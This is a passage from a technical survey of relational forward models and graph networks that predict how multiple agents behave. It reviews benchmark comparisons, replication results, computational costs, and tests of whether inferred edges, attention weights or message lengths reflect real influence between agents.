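The relational forward model chains three graph networks: an encoder, a recurrent network that Tacchetti and colleagues call a GraphGRU, and a decoder. The encoder's three functions are feed-forward networks with 64 units and one hidden layer. The GraphGRU's three functions are GRUs, each with a hidden state of 32 numbers. The GraphGRU takes the encoder's output and its own state graph from the previous time step. The decoder has the same structure as the encoder and outputs a probability for every action of every agent.

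Using several graph networks in sequence lets information travel further. Suppose the partner will join a hunt only if the ego agent is already beside the stag. In the encoder, the ego agent's node receives the stag's message, so its new vector can record that a stag is close. In the GraphGRU, the ego agent's message to the partner can include this information. A network with only one round of messages would have to compute it from the sum of the stag's and the ego agent's messages to the partner.

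The GraphGRU's memory consists of 50 vectors of 32 numbers each, or 1,600 numbers: one vector for each of the 17 nodes and 32 edges, plus one global vector. The edge from the northern stag to the partner has its own vector, which could record that the partner has been approaching that stag for three steps.

### Counting the steps before a mistake

Tacchetti and colleagues tested the model in three games. In Cooperative Navigation, two agents have 20 steps to cover two tiles on a 6 × 6 grid and keep them covered. The Coin Game is a version of the game that Raileanu and colleagues used. It has twelve coins on an 8 × 8 grid and lasts only 10 steps, so an agent has to work out its partner's secret colour quickly. The stag game lasts 32 steps.

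For each game, they trained a population of four agents by reinforcement learning and drew each episode's players from it at random. They then recorded 500,000 episodes of the trained agents for training the models and another 2,500 for testing and analysis. They trained each model to predict the recorded actions, using a million training steps of 128 episodes each.

The score is the average number of steps before the first wrong prediction, so it magnifies differences in accuracy. If a model predicts each of two agents correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right in 81% of steps and averages 0.81/0.19 ≈ 4.3 steps before its first error. At 95% accuracy, it averages about nine.

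In Cooperative Navigation, all the models scored about the same. In the other two games, the relational forward model had the longest runs. Tacchetti and colleagues describe its lead over Neural Relational Inference (NRI), a similar model that infers the edges from data, as substantial. In reading notes on the paper, Vitaly Kurin puts this lead at about one step and calls NRI close. For a model whose runs last 4.3 steps, one extra step corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 90% to about 92%, so both descriptions can be right. The published error bars cover variation between 128 episodes, so they don't show how much retraining the models would change the ranking.

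### What each baseline leaves out

| Baseline | Difference from the full model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward graph network | no GraphGRU | beat VAIN in the stag game |
| No relations | each node has an edge only to itself | among the two worst |
| MLP and LSTM | one list of all the node vectors, no graph | among the two worst |
| NRI | infers the edges from data | behind in the Coin Game and the stag game |
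| VAIN | one feed-forward pass, with attention weights in place of message vectors | behind the full model |

The feed-forward version tests the value of memory, and Kurin found it surprising how well it did. Removing the GraphGRU also removed one of the three rounds of messages, so the lack of memory may not account for all of this version's deficit. However, the scoring method probably understates how much memory helps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models* (Höpner, 2020), a master's thesis that repeated part of the study, points out that the score favours models that predict well early in an episode. A model that gets only the first step wrong scores zero. Memory can't help at that step because there is nothing to remember yet, and a partner's secret colour becomes clear only after it has made several moves.

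Höpner's results fit this explanation. The thesis includes predictors that count how often an agent took each action in similar situations. Adding several of the agent's previous actions to the definition of a situation raised overall accuracy but did not lengthen the runs without error. Adding the other agent's position lengthened those runs but did not raise overall accuracy.

In the model without relations, no agent's node receives a message from any apple or stag. But the global vector adds up all the nodes and feeds into the next network in the chain. If this version kept the global vector, as its description as a "full fledged" relational forward model suggests, every agent still had access to a pooled summary of the scene. Its poor result would then mean that a pooled sum is a weak substitute for pairwise messages, as the theory about sums and pairs would predict.

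The comparison with the LSTM is harder to interpret because Tacchetti and colleagues did not match the models' sizes. By a rough count from the published layer sizes, the relational forward model has about four times as many weights. The difference in memory is much larger, since the LSTM has 32 hidden units for the whole scene and the GraphGRU has 1,600. Some of the LSTM's errors may therefore come from too little capacity. But the model without relations had a memory vector for every node and also predicted poorly, so size is probably not the main reason.

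NRI is the closest match to the full model. Tacchetti and colleagues say that the two are identical except for NRI's step of inferring the edges, and suggest that this step may not suit games in which the importance of a relation emerges over time. VAIN computes a single attention weight for each edge, where the relational forward model computes a vector. Since VAIN has no memory, it is fairer to compare it with the feed-forward version of the relational forward model, which did better than VAIN in the stag game. Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that message vectors are better than attention weights for this task. But the feed-forward version has two rounds of messages and VAIN has only one, so the extra round may have helped.

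### Other data, other rivals

Sun, Kauvar and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction Modeling with Multiplex Attention*, rebuilt several of these models to predict movement. The data came from a simulated crowd of five agents, the PHASE simulations, in which two agents push a ball to a landmark, and recordings of professional basketball. Each model saw 24 time steps and predicted the next 10. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true positions, in metres for basketball.

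| Data | Feed-forward, one list | Graph attention and LSTM | NRI | Relational forward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.241 | 0.306 | 0.217 | 0.156 |
| PHASE | 1.024 | 1.545 | 0.986 | 0.892 |
| Basketball | 1.113 | 0.978 | 0.946 | 0.839 |

The relational forward model had the lowest error of these four on all three datasets, though Sun and colleagues' model, which infers several kinds of relation at once, did even better. Combining a graph with recurrence did not always help, since the network with graph attention and an LSTM did worse than the plain feed-forward network on two of the three datasets.

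Unlike the original, the model that Sun and colleagues call a relational forward model infers its edges, as NRI does. The two models have nearly the same architecture, but NRI trains as a variational autoencoder and the relational forward model trains only to predict. Its lead over NRI in the table must therefore come mainly from this difference in training. NRI's variational training may also have lowered NRI's accuracy somewhat in the original study, where Tacchetti and colleagues blamed the inferred edges.

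A different comparison network did better than the graph network in *Should I tear down this wall?* (Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2020). Several of the team, including Tacchetti, had worked on the original model. The networks predicted how much reward each of five players would collect in the rest of an episode of one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if players keep a body of water clean. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. The graph network was a simplified relational forward model with a single round of messages and no memory. It was compared with a feed-forward network that received everything as one list and a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole grid.

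| Game | Feed-forward, one list | Graph network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, squared error | 775 | 757 | 748 |
| Harvest, squared error | 1485 | 1291 | 1205 |

The convolutional network predicted best in both games. Its built-in assumptions suit a grid, where a gap in a wall works the same way wherever it is. Kramár and colleagues then used the predictions to choose changes to the environment, such as where to add a wall. The training episodes contained no such changes, so the networks had to extrapolate. Choices based on the graph network beat random choices in all eleven tasks, while those based on each of the other networks did worse than random in two. When the task was to add a wall in Harvest to raise the players' total reward, the graph network's choices gained 13.4 points, the feed-forward network's 6.5 and the convolutional network's nothing.

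The most accurate network on familiar episodes was therefore not the most reliable in altered environments. Kramár and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about architectures from so few games. The networks also differed a lot in size and depth.

### What the length of a message reveals

A relational forward model is trained only to predict actions, with no labels showing which entity influenced which agent. Tacchetti and colleagues still found information about influence in the lengths of the messages in the output graph. Each message is a vector, and its length, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the message (3, 4) has length 5.

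In the stag game, the length of the message from a stag or apple to an agent helped to predict whether the agent would move towards or away from it at the next step. This relationship was much weaker beyond the few senders with the longest messages. A stag's messages to the agents grew longer when the stag became available and shorter after the agents caught it.

The messages between the two agents concern social influence. They were longer when there was a stag, which takes two agents to hunt, but the appearance of an apple made no significant difference (p = 0.27). They were also longer when apples were scarce and the agents had to compete for them (the correlation between the number of apples and message length was −0.39).

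These patterns make sense, but the training method does not guarantee them. In *Graph Neural Network Systems For Behavior Prediction And Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind patent application, Song, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) call the link between a message's length and its importance a hypothesis. To see how it could fail, suppose an agent receives two single-number messages, 3 and 1, and the node function uses their sum, 4. Another network could subtract 3 from every message, giving 0 and −2, and then add 6 to the sum in its node function. The total is still 4, so every prediction is the same, but the longer message now comes from the other sender. In the two-agent stag game, each agent always receives 16 messages, so a constant correction would work in every episode.

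One remedy is to penalize long messages during training. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), which applied graph networks to physical systems, argues that messages will match the true forces between bodies if they have as few dimensions as possible. If the right number of dimensions is unknown, the designer can add a penalty that pushes the entries of each message towards zero. A network that subtracted 3 from every message would then be penalized on every edge with no influence. The relational forward model had no such penalty, so the evidence that its message lengths track influence is that they matched the agents' behaviour in one game.

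*MAGIC* (2026) measures influence more directly. It uses a learned model of the game to simulate several steps after an agent's original action and again after an alternative action, with every agent following its current policy. It then compares the two simulated futures to find what the action changed. This requires the agents' policies, whereas measuring message lengths requires only recordings of their behaviour, so Tacchetti and colleagues could in principle apply their method to people or animals.

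### Does the partner help or get in the way?

A long message can mean that the partner is helping or that it is competing for the same apple. To separate these cases, Tacchetti and colleagues trained another relational forward model to predict how much reward each agent would earn in the rest of the episode. They then compared two predictions for agent 1, with and without the edge from agent 2:

difference = R̂(with the edge) − R̂(without the edge).

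If the model predicts 24 points with the edge and 20 without it, the difference is +4, and agent 2 is helping. If it predicts 18 with the edge instead, the difference is −2, and agent 2 is hindering. Half of the training graphs had no edges between the agents, so removing the edge did not give the model an unfamiliar input.

Without the edge, the model should average over the states agent 2 could plausibly be in, given everything else on the grid. A difference of +4 therefore means agent 2 is more useful where it is now than it would be on average. It doesn't mean agent 1 would lose four points if it were alone. The comparison also requires that cutting the edge remove all information about agent 2, but a global vector that sums over all nodes could bring some of it back.

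The difference was positive around the capture of a stag, and larger just before it than just after. Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that agents are most valuable to each other when they catch a stag. Kurin found the drop less convincing, because an agent has less reward left to earn once the stag is caught. For example, if a partner always added 20% to expected reward, its contribution would fall from 4 points to 2 as the expected reward fell from 20 to 10. Kurin suggests measuring the difference as a percentage.

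### Giving the predictions to a learning agent

In their last experiment, Tacchetti and colleagues built the relational forward model into a single learning agent, whose partners had already finished training. The agent's policy network received the grid as an image, and the relational forward model added a layer showing where each partner would probably go. If the model gave a partner a 30% chance of moving up and a 70% chance of moving down, this layer had the value 0.3 in the cell above the partner and 0.7 in the cell below.

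The model started untrained and learned from the partners' actions while the policy learned from reward. Song and colleagues explain that the reward signal did not change the model's weights, so the model's output remained a prediction of the partners' actions.

| Game | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag game, two players, steps to score above 25 | about 600,000 | about 1 million |
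| Stag game, four players, steps to reach similar scores | about 500,000 | about 1 million |
| Cooperative Navigation, relative number of steps | 1 | 2 |

In the Coin Game, agents with the model also learned faster. Partway through training, they showed a clearer preference for coins of their partner's colour over the harmful ones, which suggests they were better at inferring that colour. But agents with and without the model both did far better than Raileanu and colleagues' agents in the original version of the game. Tacchetti and colleagues suspect that the earlier baselines were weak and that the game is easier than it looks.

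They stress that the model gave the learner no new information, because every agent could already see the whole grid, but it did present that information in a more convenient form. The policy network had to find agents, stags and apples in an image, while the relational forward model received them as a list of labelled nodes with exact positions. Some of the gain could come from this difference. Giving an agent another kind of predictor with the same information, such as the LSTM, would have been a useful control. Kurin also asks why the other predictors were never tested inside agents. The experiment therefore supports adding a model of the partner, but it doesn't establish that the model should be a graph network.

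### Höpner's replication

Höpner's thesis appears to be the only published attempt to replicate the agent experiment. Höpner repeated it in Cooperative Navigation and the stag game but left out the Coin Game because the original gain there was small. Höpner also measured training time.

In both games, the relational forward model made longer runs of correct predictions than any of the count-based predictors, but it fell well short of the original results. To find out why, Höpner trained the MLP and LSTM baseline on the same recordings from Cooperative Navigation. It predicted 94.4% of actions correctly, which was also worse than in the original study, so the problem was not specific to the graph network. Changing the training settings made little difference. The partners may have been harder to predict than in the original study.

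In Cooperative Navigation, agents walk to a tile and then stand on it, so always predicting "stay" is right 88% of the time. An accuracy of 94.4% is only about 6 percentage points better.

Höpner then trained agents with and without predictions. In Cooperative Navigation, the relational forward model did not noticeably reduce the number of steps the learner needed. Höpner also tested perfect predictions, by letting the partner choose its action first and passing its action probabilities to the learner. These did not noticeably reduce the number of steps either, so a more accurate model could not have helped. The learner may have had trouble using probabilities presented as an image. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), which uses a relational forward model for teams of changing size, avoids this difficulty by using the predicted actions directly to calculate the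 value of the learner's own actions.

Höpner thinks it more likely that the learner did not need the predictions. The trained agents went to the nearest tile and switched to the other one if another agent was already there. That policy depends on the partner's current position and hardly at all on its next move.

The benefit reappeared in the stag game, where agents with the relational forward model reached an average reward of 20 after roughly three million fewer steps. The results with perfect predictions and with counts varied too much between runs to interpret.

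Several differences limit what the replication can say about the original:

- Höpner trained each agent four times in Cooperative Navigation and only twice in the stag game, so chance could account for part of the three million steps.
- The partners had trained with one fixed companion, whereas the original partners came from a population of four. In the stag game they raced each other to the nearest apple and did not hunt together.
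- Episodes of Cooperative Navigation lasted 30 steps instead of 20.
- Höpner wrote new code with a different graph library, and acknowledges that some part of the original method may have been misunderstood.

The partners' behavior matters most in the stag game. If they never hunt, predicting them helps the learner compete for apples, but the replication does not test whether the model makes cooperation easier to learn.

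### The cost of each prediction

Saving steps doesn't necessarily save time. Höpner measured how long the computer took to play five steps and then update the networks.

| Game | No agent model | Relational forward model | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 0.110 s | 0.328 s | 0.110 s |
| Stag game | 0.322 s | 0.627 s | 0.350 s |

To match a plain agent's training time, an agent with the relational forward model has to learn in 51% of the steps (0.322/0.627) in the stag game and 34% in Cooperative Navigation. In the stag game, a saving of three million steps would have offset the extra computation only if the plain agent had needed no more than about six million. The plain agent needed more than that, and it reached a reward of 20 up to ten hours sooner.

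Tacchetti and colleagues' agents needed 60% of the plain agents' steps in the two-player stag game, but at Höpner's speeds they would have taken 0.6 × 0.627/0.322 = 1.17 times as long to train. In Cooperative Navigation, with half the steps, they would have taken about one and a half times as long. In the four-player game, training times would be roughly equal if each step took as long as in the two-player game, but the graph has 72 edges instead of 32, so each step would probably take longer. These are only estimates, since the original team used different hardware and software, but they cast doubt on Song and colleagues' statement that training with the system uses less computation than some other techniques, at least for games like these.

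Höpner used a fast graph library and processed as much as possible in parallel, but notes that a more efficient implementation may exist. Count-based predictors are an alternative that needs much less computation. In the stag game, they increased the time per update by less than 10%, but it is unclear whether they reduce the number of steps.

Whether the model shortens training also depends on how quickly the agent can gather experience. Höpner's computer simulated a step of the stag game in about two thousandths of a second, so extra experience took almost no time to gather. If each update also required a one-second wait for a slower simulator or a physical robot, it would take 1.322 seconds without the model and 1.627 seconds with it. An agent that used the model and needed 60% as many steps would then finish training in about 74% of the time.

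## Do trained models find and use the real influences between agents?

The designer of a relational forward model chooses which edges exist, and training determines what the messages contain, but neither guarantees that a message reflects a real influence between agents. Suppose two hunters both walk towards the northern stag because each can see it. One hunter's movements then help to predict the other's, even if neither reacts to the other. An agent can therefore influence the network's prediction of another agent without influencing that agent, so a test for one kind of influence does not necessarily test for the other.

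### Guessing the graph from movement

Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, built a network that has to work out the graph for itself. Its input is a recording of how several objects moved. Neural Relational Inference (NRI) processes the recording as follows:

1. The encoder turns each object's whole path into a vector and computes a message for every pair of objects.
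2. Each object adds up its incoming messages, and the encoder uses the results to compute a new vector for every pair. The vector for A and B can now take account of C, which may be the reason that both of them turned.
3. The encoder converts each pair's vector into probabilities for a few edge types and draws one type at random. The draw is slightly blurred, because training cannot adjust the encoder through a sharp choice.
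4. The decoder has a separate message network for each edge type. It computes each pair's message with the network for the type drawn, adds up the messages at each object and predicts how the object's position and velocity will change.

The designer can reserve one type for "no edge", which sends no message. The other types have no meaning in advance.

The encoder and decoder train together to maximise

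E[log p(paths | edges)] − KL,

which has the same form as the objective of Papoudakis and Albrecht's variational autoencoder, except that the embedding is now a graph. The KL term compares the encoder's probabilities with those the designer expects. For recordings of people walking, Kipf and colleagues set the expected probability of "no edge" at 0.91 and that of each of three other types at 0.03. If the encoder is certain that a pair has no edge, the penalty is −ln 0.91 = 0.09, but if it is certain of another type, the penalty is −ln 0.03 = 3.5. An edge is worth including only if it improves the predictions enough to cover the difference.

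The decoder can also learn to ignore the edges. Over a single time step, an object moves in almost a straight line whatever is pulling on it, so leaving out the interactions barely raises the error. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own output, so that errors would build up. Even so, training with much larger steps often produced decoders that ignored the graph.

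### Edges with and without an answer key

In simulations, the true edges are known and can be compared with those a model infers. Kipf and colleagues tested NRI on particles connected at random by springs, charged particles that attract or repel one another, and oscillators that affect one another's rhythm. NRI never received the true edges. The table gives the percentage of edges it identified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

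| System | Correlation between paths | NRI | Encoder trained on the true edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 particles with springs | 52.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 charged particles | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| 5 oscillators | 62.8 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| 10 particles with springs | 50.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| 10 charged particles | 51.4 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| 10 oscillators | 59.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

Correlation between objects' movements predicted connections little better than guessing, so objects that move alike are often not connected. NRI also correctly classified 98.4% of pairs as unconnected when five particles had no springs, although about half the pairs in its training data were connected.

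With ten charged particles, the same encoder found 94.6% of the edges when it was trained on the true edges, so the paths contained enough information. Training it to predict movement did not lead it to use all of that information. Particles far apart hardly affect each other, so a wrong edge between them adds little prediction error. With five charged particles, NRI got about 18% of the edges wrong, but its prediction error was only 6% higher than that of a decoder given the true graph after ten steps, and 24% higher after twenty.

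Recordings of people don't include the true influences, so a model's edges can't be checked against them. For one person walking, with 31 tracked points on the body, NRI's edges mostly connected a hand to the other hand and the feet. Using the skeleton as the graph instead gave worse predictions. Both hands follow the rhythm of the stride without pulling on each other, so an edge between them probably means that one hand's motion helps predict the other's.

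The basketball data covered the pick and roll, a play in which one attacker blocks the defender of the player with the ball. One edge type mostly connected the ball and its handler to everyone else, and the other mostly connected the remaining three players to one another. This fits the play, but NRI predicted no better than a version that connected every pair in the same way, so its predictions give no extra reason to think the edges show real influences. With springs, the error after ten steps was about 500 times smaller with the inferred graph than with the fully connected one.

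Simulated social behaviour is closer to human behaviour than simulated springs are, and its true influences are known, unlike those in basketball. Sun and colleagues used a crowd in which the simulator assigns each agent another to follow, which gives a true social graph. *Neural Interaction Energy for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports that the graphs its model inferred were over 90% accurate on a crowd of this kind and on PHASE. But these agents follow programmed rules, and people may change whom they respond to from one moment to the next.

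During training, NRI holds edges fixed throughout each recording. After training, it can re-estimate them at every step, which improved its predictions of walking. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026) lists later versions that allow edges to change over time. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) drops the random draw and learns a table of edge strengths directly, along with a continuous-time model of movement.

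### Reducing a relation to one number

Hoshen (2017), in *VAIN*, had a different goal, which was to avoid running a network on every pair of agents. With ten agents there are 90 ordered pairs, while VAIN runs its encoder only ten times. For each agent j, the encoder outputs a message eⱼ and an attention vector aⱼ of ten numbers. Agent i receives the weighted average Σⱼ wᵢⱼeⱼ of the others' messages, with

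wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖aᵢ − aₖ‖²),

where k runs over all the other agents. If the attention vectors were single numbers, with agent i at 0 and two others at 1 and 2, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05.

This formula limits what a weight can mean. An agent's weights add up to one even if it responds to nobody. The distance between two attention vectors is also the same in both directions, so if a follower reacts to a leader who ignores it, only the scaling or the later layers can represent the difference.

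Hoshen compared VAIN with a network without interactions, CommNet (which weights all other agents equally), and an interaction network (which processes every pair of agents).

| Task | No interactions | Equal weights | Every pair | VAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chess piece moves next, accuracy | 13.3% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Soccer players' positions, error | 1.08 m | 1.04 m | 1.04 m | 1.03 m |
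| Bouncing balls, error | 0.547 | 0.510 | 0.139 | 0.135 |

The difference between VAIN and CommNet, which weights all agents equally, indicates how much the attention weights improve prediction. For the balls, they reduced the error by nearly three quarters, and the attention map made sense, with a much larger weight on a ball on a collision course than on a closer ball that was going to miss. The soccer map also looked sensible, with the largest weights on nearby players and almost none on the goalkeeper, but equal weights predicted nearly as well. In chess, the weights improved accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, yet Hoshen could not easily interpret them. Whether an attention map looks sensible is therefore not a reliable guide to how much the weights improve prediction.

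### Dividing the credit between neighbours

Another approach is to keep the weights fixed, remove agents from the input and measure the error. Here, the modelled agent's neighbours are all the other agents in the scene.

Removing neighbours one at a time can mislead. Suppose a car brakes because two pedestrians, A and B, are crossing in front of it, and the network's error depends as follows on which of them it receives:

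- neither pedestrian: 6 metres
- only A: 2 metres
- only B: 3 metres
- both: 2 metres

Removing B when both pedestrians are present does not change the error, even though B would have been very useful if A had been missing. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, account for this by averaging each neighbour's contribution over every order in which the neighbours could be added. If A is added first, A reduces the error by 4 metres and B by 0. If B is added first, B reduces it by 3 and A by 1. The Shapley value of A is therefore (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and that of B is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. These add up to 4 metres, the whole improvement from 6 to 2.

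For n neighbours, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S runs over all groups of neighbours without i, and v(S) is the network's performance when it receives only the group S. Twenty neighbours form more than a million groups, so researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to networks that predict how people and vehicles move. They removed a neighbour by cutting its edge to the modelled agent. For each scene they recorded the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged these values over scenes. As a control, they added a random agent from another moment or scene; this agent should contribute nothing.

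Three of the datasets were standard benchmarks: ETH-UCY (pedestrians), the Stanford Drone Dataset (pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a campus) and nuScenes (city traffic). On these three, but not on the basketball data, the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, and no more than the random agent. The table gives the average error of the best of several predicted paths, with and without neighbours, in each dataset's own units.

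| Network | Dataset | With neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++ | Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++ | basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| PECNet | basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |

Makansi and colleagues also built a version of Trajectron++ with a separate edge for each neighbour, where the original merges all neighbours of the same type. Without neighbours, its basketball error rose by 57%, compared with 36% for the original. A more detailed graph therefore made more use of neighbours, but only where they mattered. (This version also had a deeper memory network.)

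They conclude that the networks are unable to use interactions on the benchmarks. The basketball results suggest a weaker conclusion: the networks can use neighbours, but learned little about them from data in which a person's own path is usually enough to predict their movement. They also note that a Shapley value near zero does not prove that no influence exists, because the network may have missed it.

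### Neighbours that help and neighbours that harm

Newer networks do use neighbours, though not reliably. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated Shapley values for five recent predictors of road traffic. They call neighbours that improved a prediction "Super Agents" and those that made it worse "Confounding Agents". The table gives the error of the best predicted path. BeTop predicts two road users jointly.

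| Network | Dataset | No neighbours | All neighbours | Super Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 |

Information about neighbours reduced the error by 6–7% on nuScenes, where it had not helped Trajectron++, and by about 20% on the Waymo recordings. Some of the Waymo reduction may be because removing the neighbours leaves an empty road, which is unfamiliar to a network trained on busy ones. Jost and colleagues stress that harmful neighbours nearly cancel out the helpful ones. This is roughly true of QEANet, but removing the harmful neighbours changed the error of MTR and EDA by less than 1%.

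The last column also makes the Super Agents look more useful than they are, because identifying them requires knowing the path the modelled agent actually took. Even if neighbours changed the predictions at random, keeping only the changes that turned out to help would lower the error.

Jost and colleagues found support for this concern when they trained QEANet five times from different random starting points. Each trained network was consistent in which neighbours helped its predictions, but the five networks agreed hardly more than chance. A particular neighbour's effect therefore depended largely on random differences between training runs. In a similar comparison of MTR with human judgements, neighbours that people considered relevant were only slightly more likely to help the prediction, and those they considered irrelevant helped about as often as expected by chance.

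To address this, they inserted a conditional information bottleneck between the encoding of the neighbours and the layers that combine it with everything else. The bottleneck adds a penalty for every bit it passes on about the neighbours that the modelled agent's own history doesn't reveal. Only information that improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty should get through.

With the bottleneck, the error on the full test set fell from 0.673 to 0.664 for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA, but rose from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. QEANet's improvement, from 1.053 to 1.042, is no larger than the variation between training runs. For MTR, the neighbours that helped still varied from one training run to another. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck does not teach a network to distinguish relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones.

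### Removing agents that should not matter

The human judgements come from Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*. Five people watched each Waymo scene and marked every road user that might affect the car that recorded it. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, yet on average only 13% qualified. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others and had three networks predict the recording car's path again. A network that had learned the real influences should have made the same prediction.

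For MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because 43% of its predictions improved and offset much of the increase in the others. The error per scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres in either direction, or 37.5% of the original error. The corresponding change was about 26% for Scene Transformer and Wayformer.

Much of this sensitivity comes from the number of road users removed. Across all the networks, deleting every irrelevant road user changed the error by an average of 0.131 metres, compared with 0.145 metres for deleting the relevant ones. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by 0.051 metres. The networks therefore responded more to relevant road users than to an equal number of irrelevant ones.

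Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rest. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data. The networks also seem to use other vehicles to infer where the road is, since some predictions broke traffic rules once the vehicles were removed. A parked car can show where the road runs without affecting anyone's driving. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training reduced the change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres in one version of MultiPath++ and also lowered its ordinary error.

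In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object that the labels miss indirect influence. If the first car in a queue brakes, the fifth eventually has to brake too, but Roelofs and colleagues told their labellers not to trace such chains. Neighbours that are individually irrelevant may also matter as a group.

Rahimi and colleagues therefore used a crowd simulator, where they could remove one pedestrian, run the scene again and measure how far the modelled pedestrian's path moved. Six networks' estimates of this effect were off by 0.024 to 0.049 for neighbours with no real effect, and by 0.33 to 0.72 for neighbours with one. The network they examined most closely usually underestimated real effects, especially when the influence was indirect.

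They take the small errors as a sign that networks already cope fairly well with irrelevant neighbours. But they counted a neighbour as irrelevant only if its true effect was below 0.02, so a network that ignored all neighbours would have done even better on this test. Tests with irrelevant neighbours therefore need a companion test with relevant ones, where such a network would do badly.

### Training for influence

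The simulator can also supply training labels. Rahimi and colleagues measured how far the embedding of a scene moves when they remove a neighbour. If neighbour j has a larger true effect than neighbour i, removing j should move the embedding further. They added the loss

max(0, dᵢ − dⱼ + m),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two distances and m is a small margin. The loss is zero once dⱼ exceeds dᵢ by at least m.

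They trained a network called AutoBots on this task in the simulator and, at the same time, on ordinary prediction with real pedestrians. With a quarter of the real data, its error on ETH-UCY was 0.516, about the same as the 0.517 that ordinary AutoBots reached with all the data. With the same quarter, adding simulated paths without the new loss did not help (0.542, against 0.539 for ordinary AutoBots), so the benefit came from the labels and not the extra examples. In basketball the error fell from 0.562 to 0.544 metres, although the simulator contained only pedestrians.

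*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) presents CRiTIC, a system that does not use such labels. Like NRI, CRiTIC first estimates a graph and then predicts from it. The graph blocks attention to neighbours without an edge, and a penalty keeps the number of edges small. In an extra task, CRiTIC reconstructs hidden parts of the agents' histories from the agents connected to them. Its predictions were up to 54% more robust when irrelevant road users changed, with little loss of accuracy, and up to 29% better on a driving dataset it had not trained on.

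The extra task is based on Granger causality, an idea from economics. X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Makansi and colleagues list the assumptions under which this means that X really influences Y. One is that no hidden factor affects both. When a traffic light turns green and one driver reacts faster than another, the faster driver's movement predicts the slower driver's. A network that does not receive the state of the light may therefore draw an edge between them.

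### When can a weight, a message or an edge be read as influence?

An attention weight describes only how much of a message gets through. A weight of 0.1 on a message of 5 contributes 0.5, more than the 0.09 from a weight of 0.9 on a message of 0.1. Later layers can also cancel either contribution. *VISTA* (2025), which predicts pedestrians' paths, describes the shifting weights in a crowd as "a clear rationale for each prediction". These weights are plausible, as were VAIN's in soccer, but testing whether the prediction depends on them requires changing them.

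*CVTA* (2026) set the attention weights of the three most attended variables to zero in a network that predicts medical measurements. The squared error rose by 0.0417, so the prediction did depend on those variables. Showing that the weights also rank the variables correctly requires a smaller increase in error when the weights of three low-weight variables are set to zero. Message lengths need a similar test, because networks with identical predictions can have messages of different lengths.

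Passing such a test shows that an inferred edge affects the prediction, but concluding that one agent influences another requires more. That conclusion is reasonable for NRI's springs, where every object was visible, forces acted between pairs, the connections stayed fixed and the true connections were available for checking. Traffic and team sports rarely meet these conditions. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) notes that methods for inferring edges generally assume that the recording includes all the agents.

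When the true graph is unknown, a researcher can train the network several times and check whether the same edges appear each time. Edges that change from run to run, as the helpful neighbours did in QEANet, describe the network rather than the agents. Edges that appear each time could still reflect a shared cause, such as the traffic light. To rule that out, the researcher has to change what one agent does and see whether the other reacts. This is easy in a simulator or with artificial agents, but rarely possible with recordings of people.

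## What happens when agents join, leave or change order?

The cars around a self-driving car change from minute to minute, and a rescue robot may have to work with whichever other robots turn up. An ego agent may therefore face a larger or smaller group than any it trained with, and some networks cannot take a group of a different size as input.

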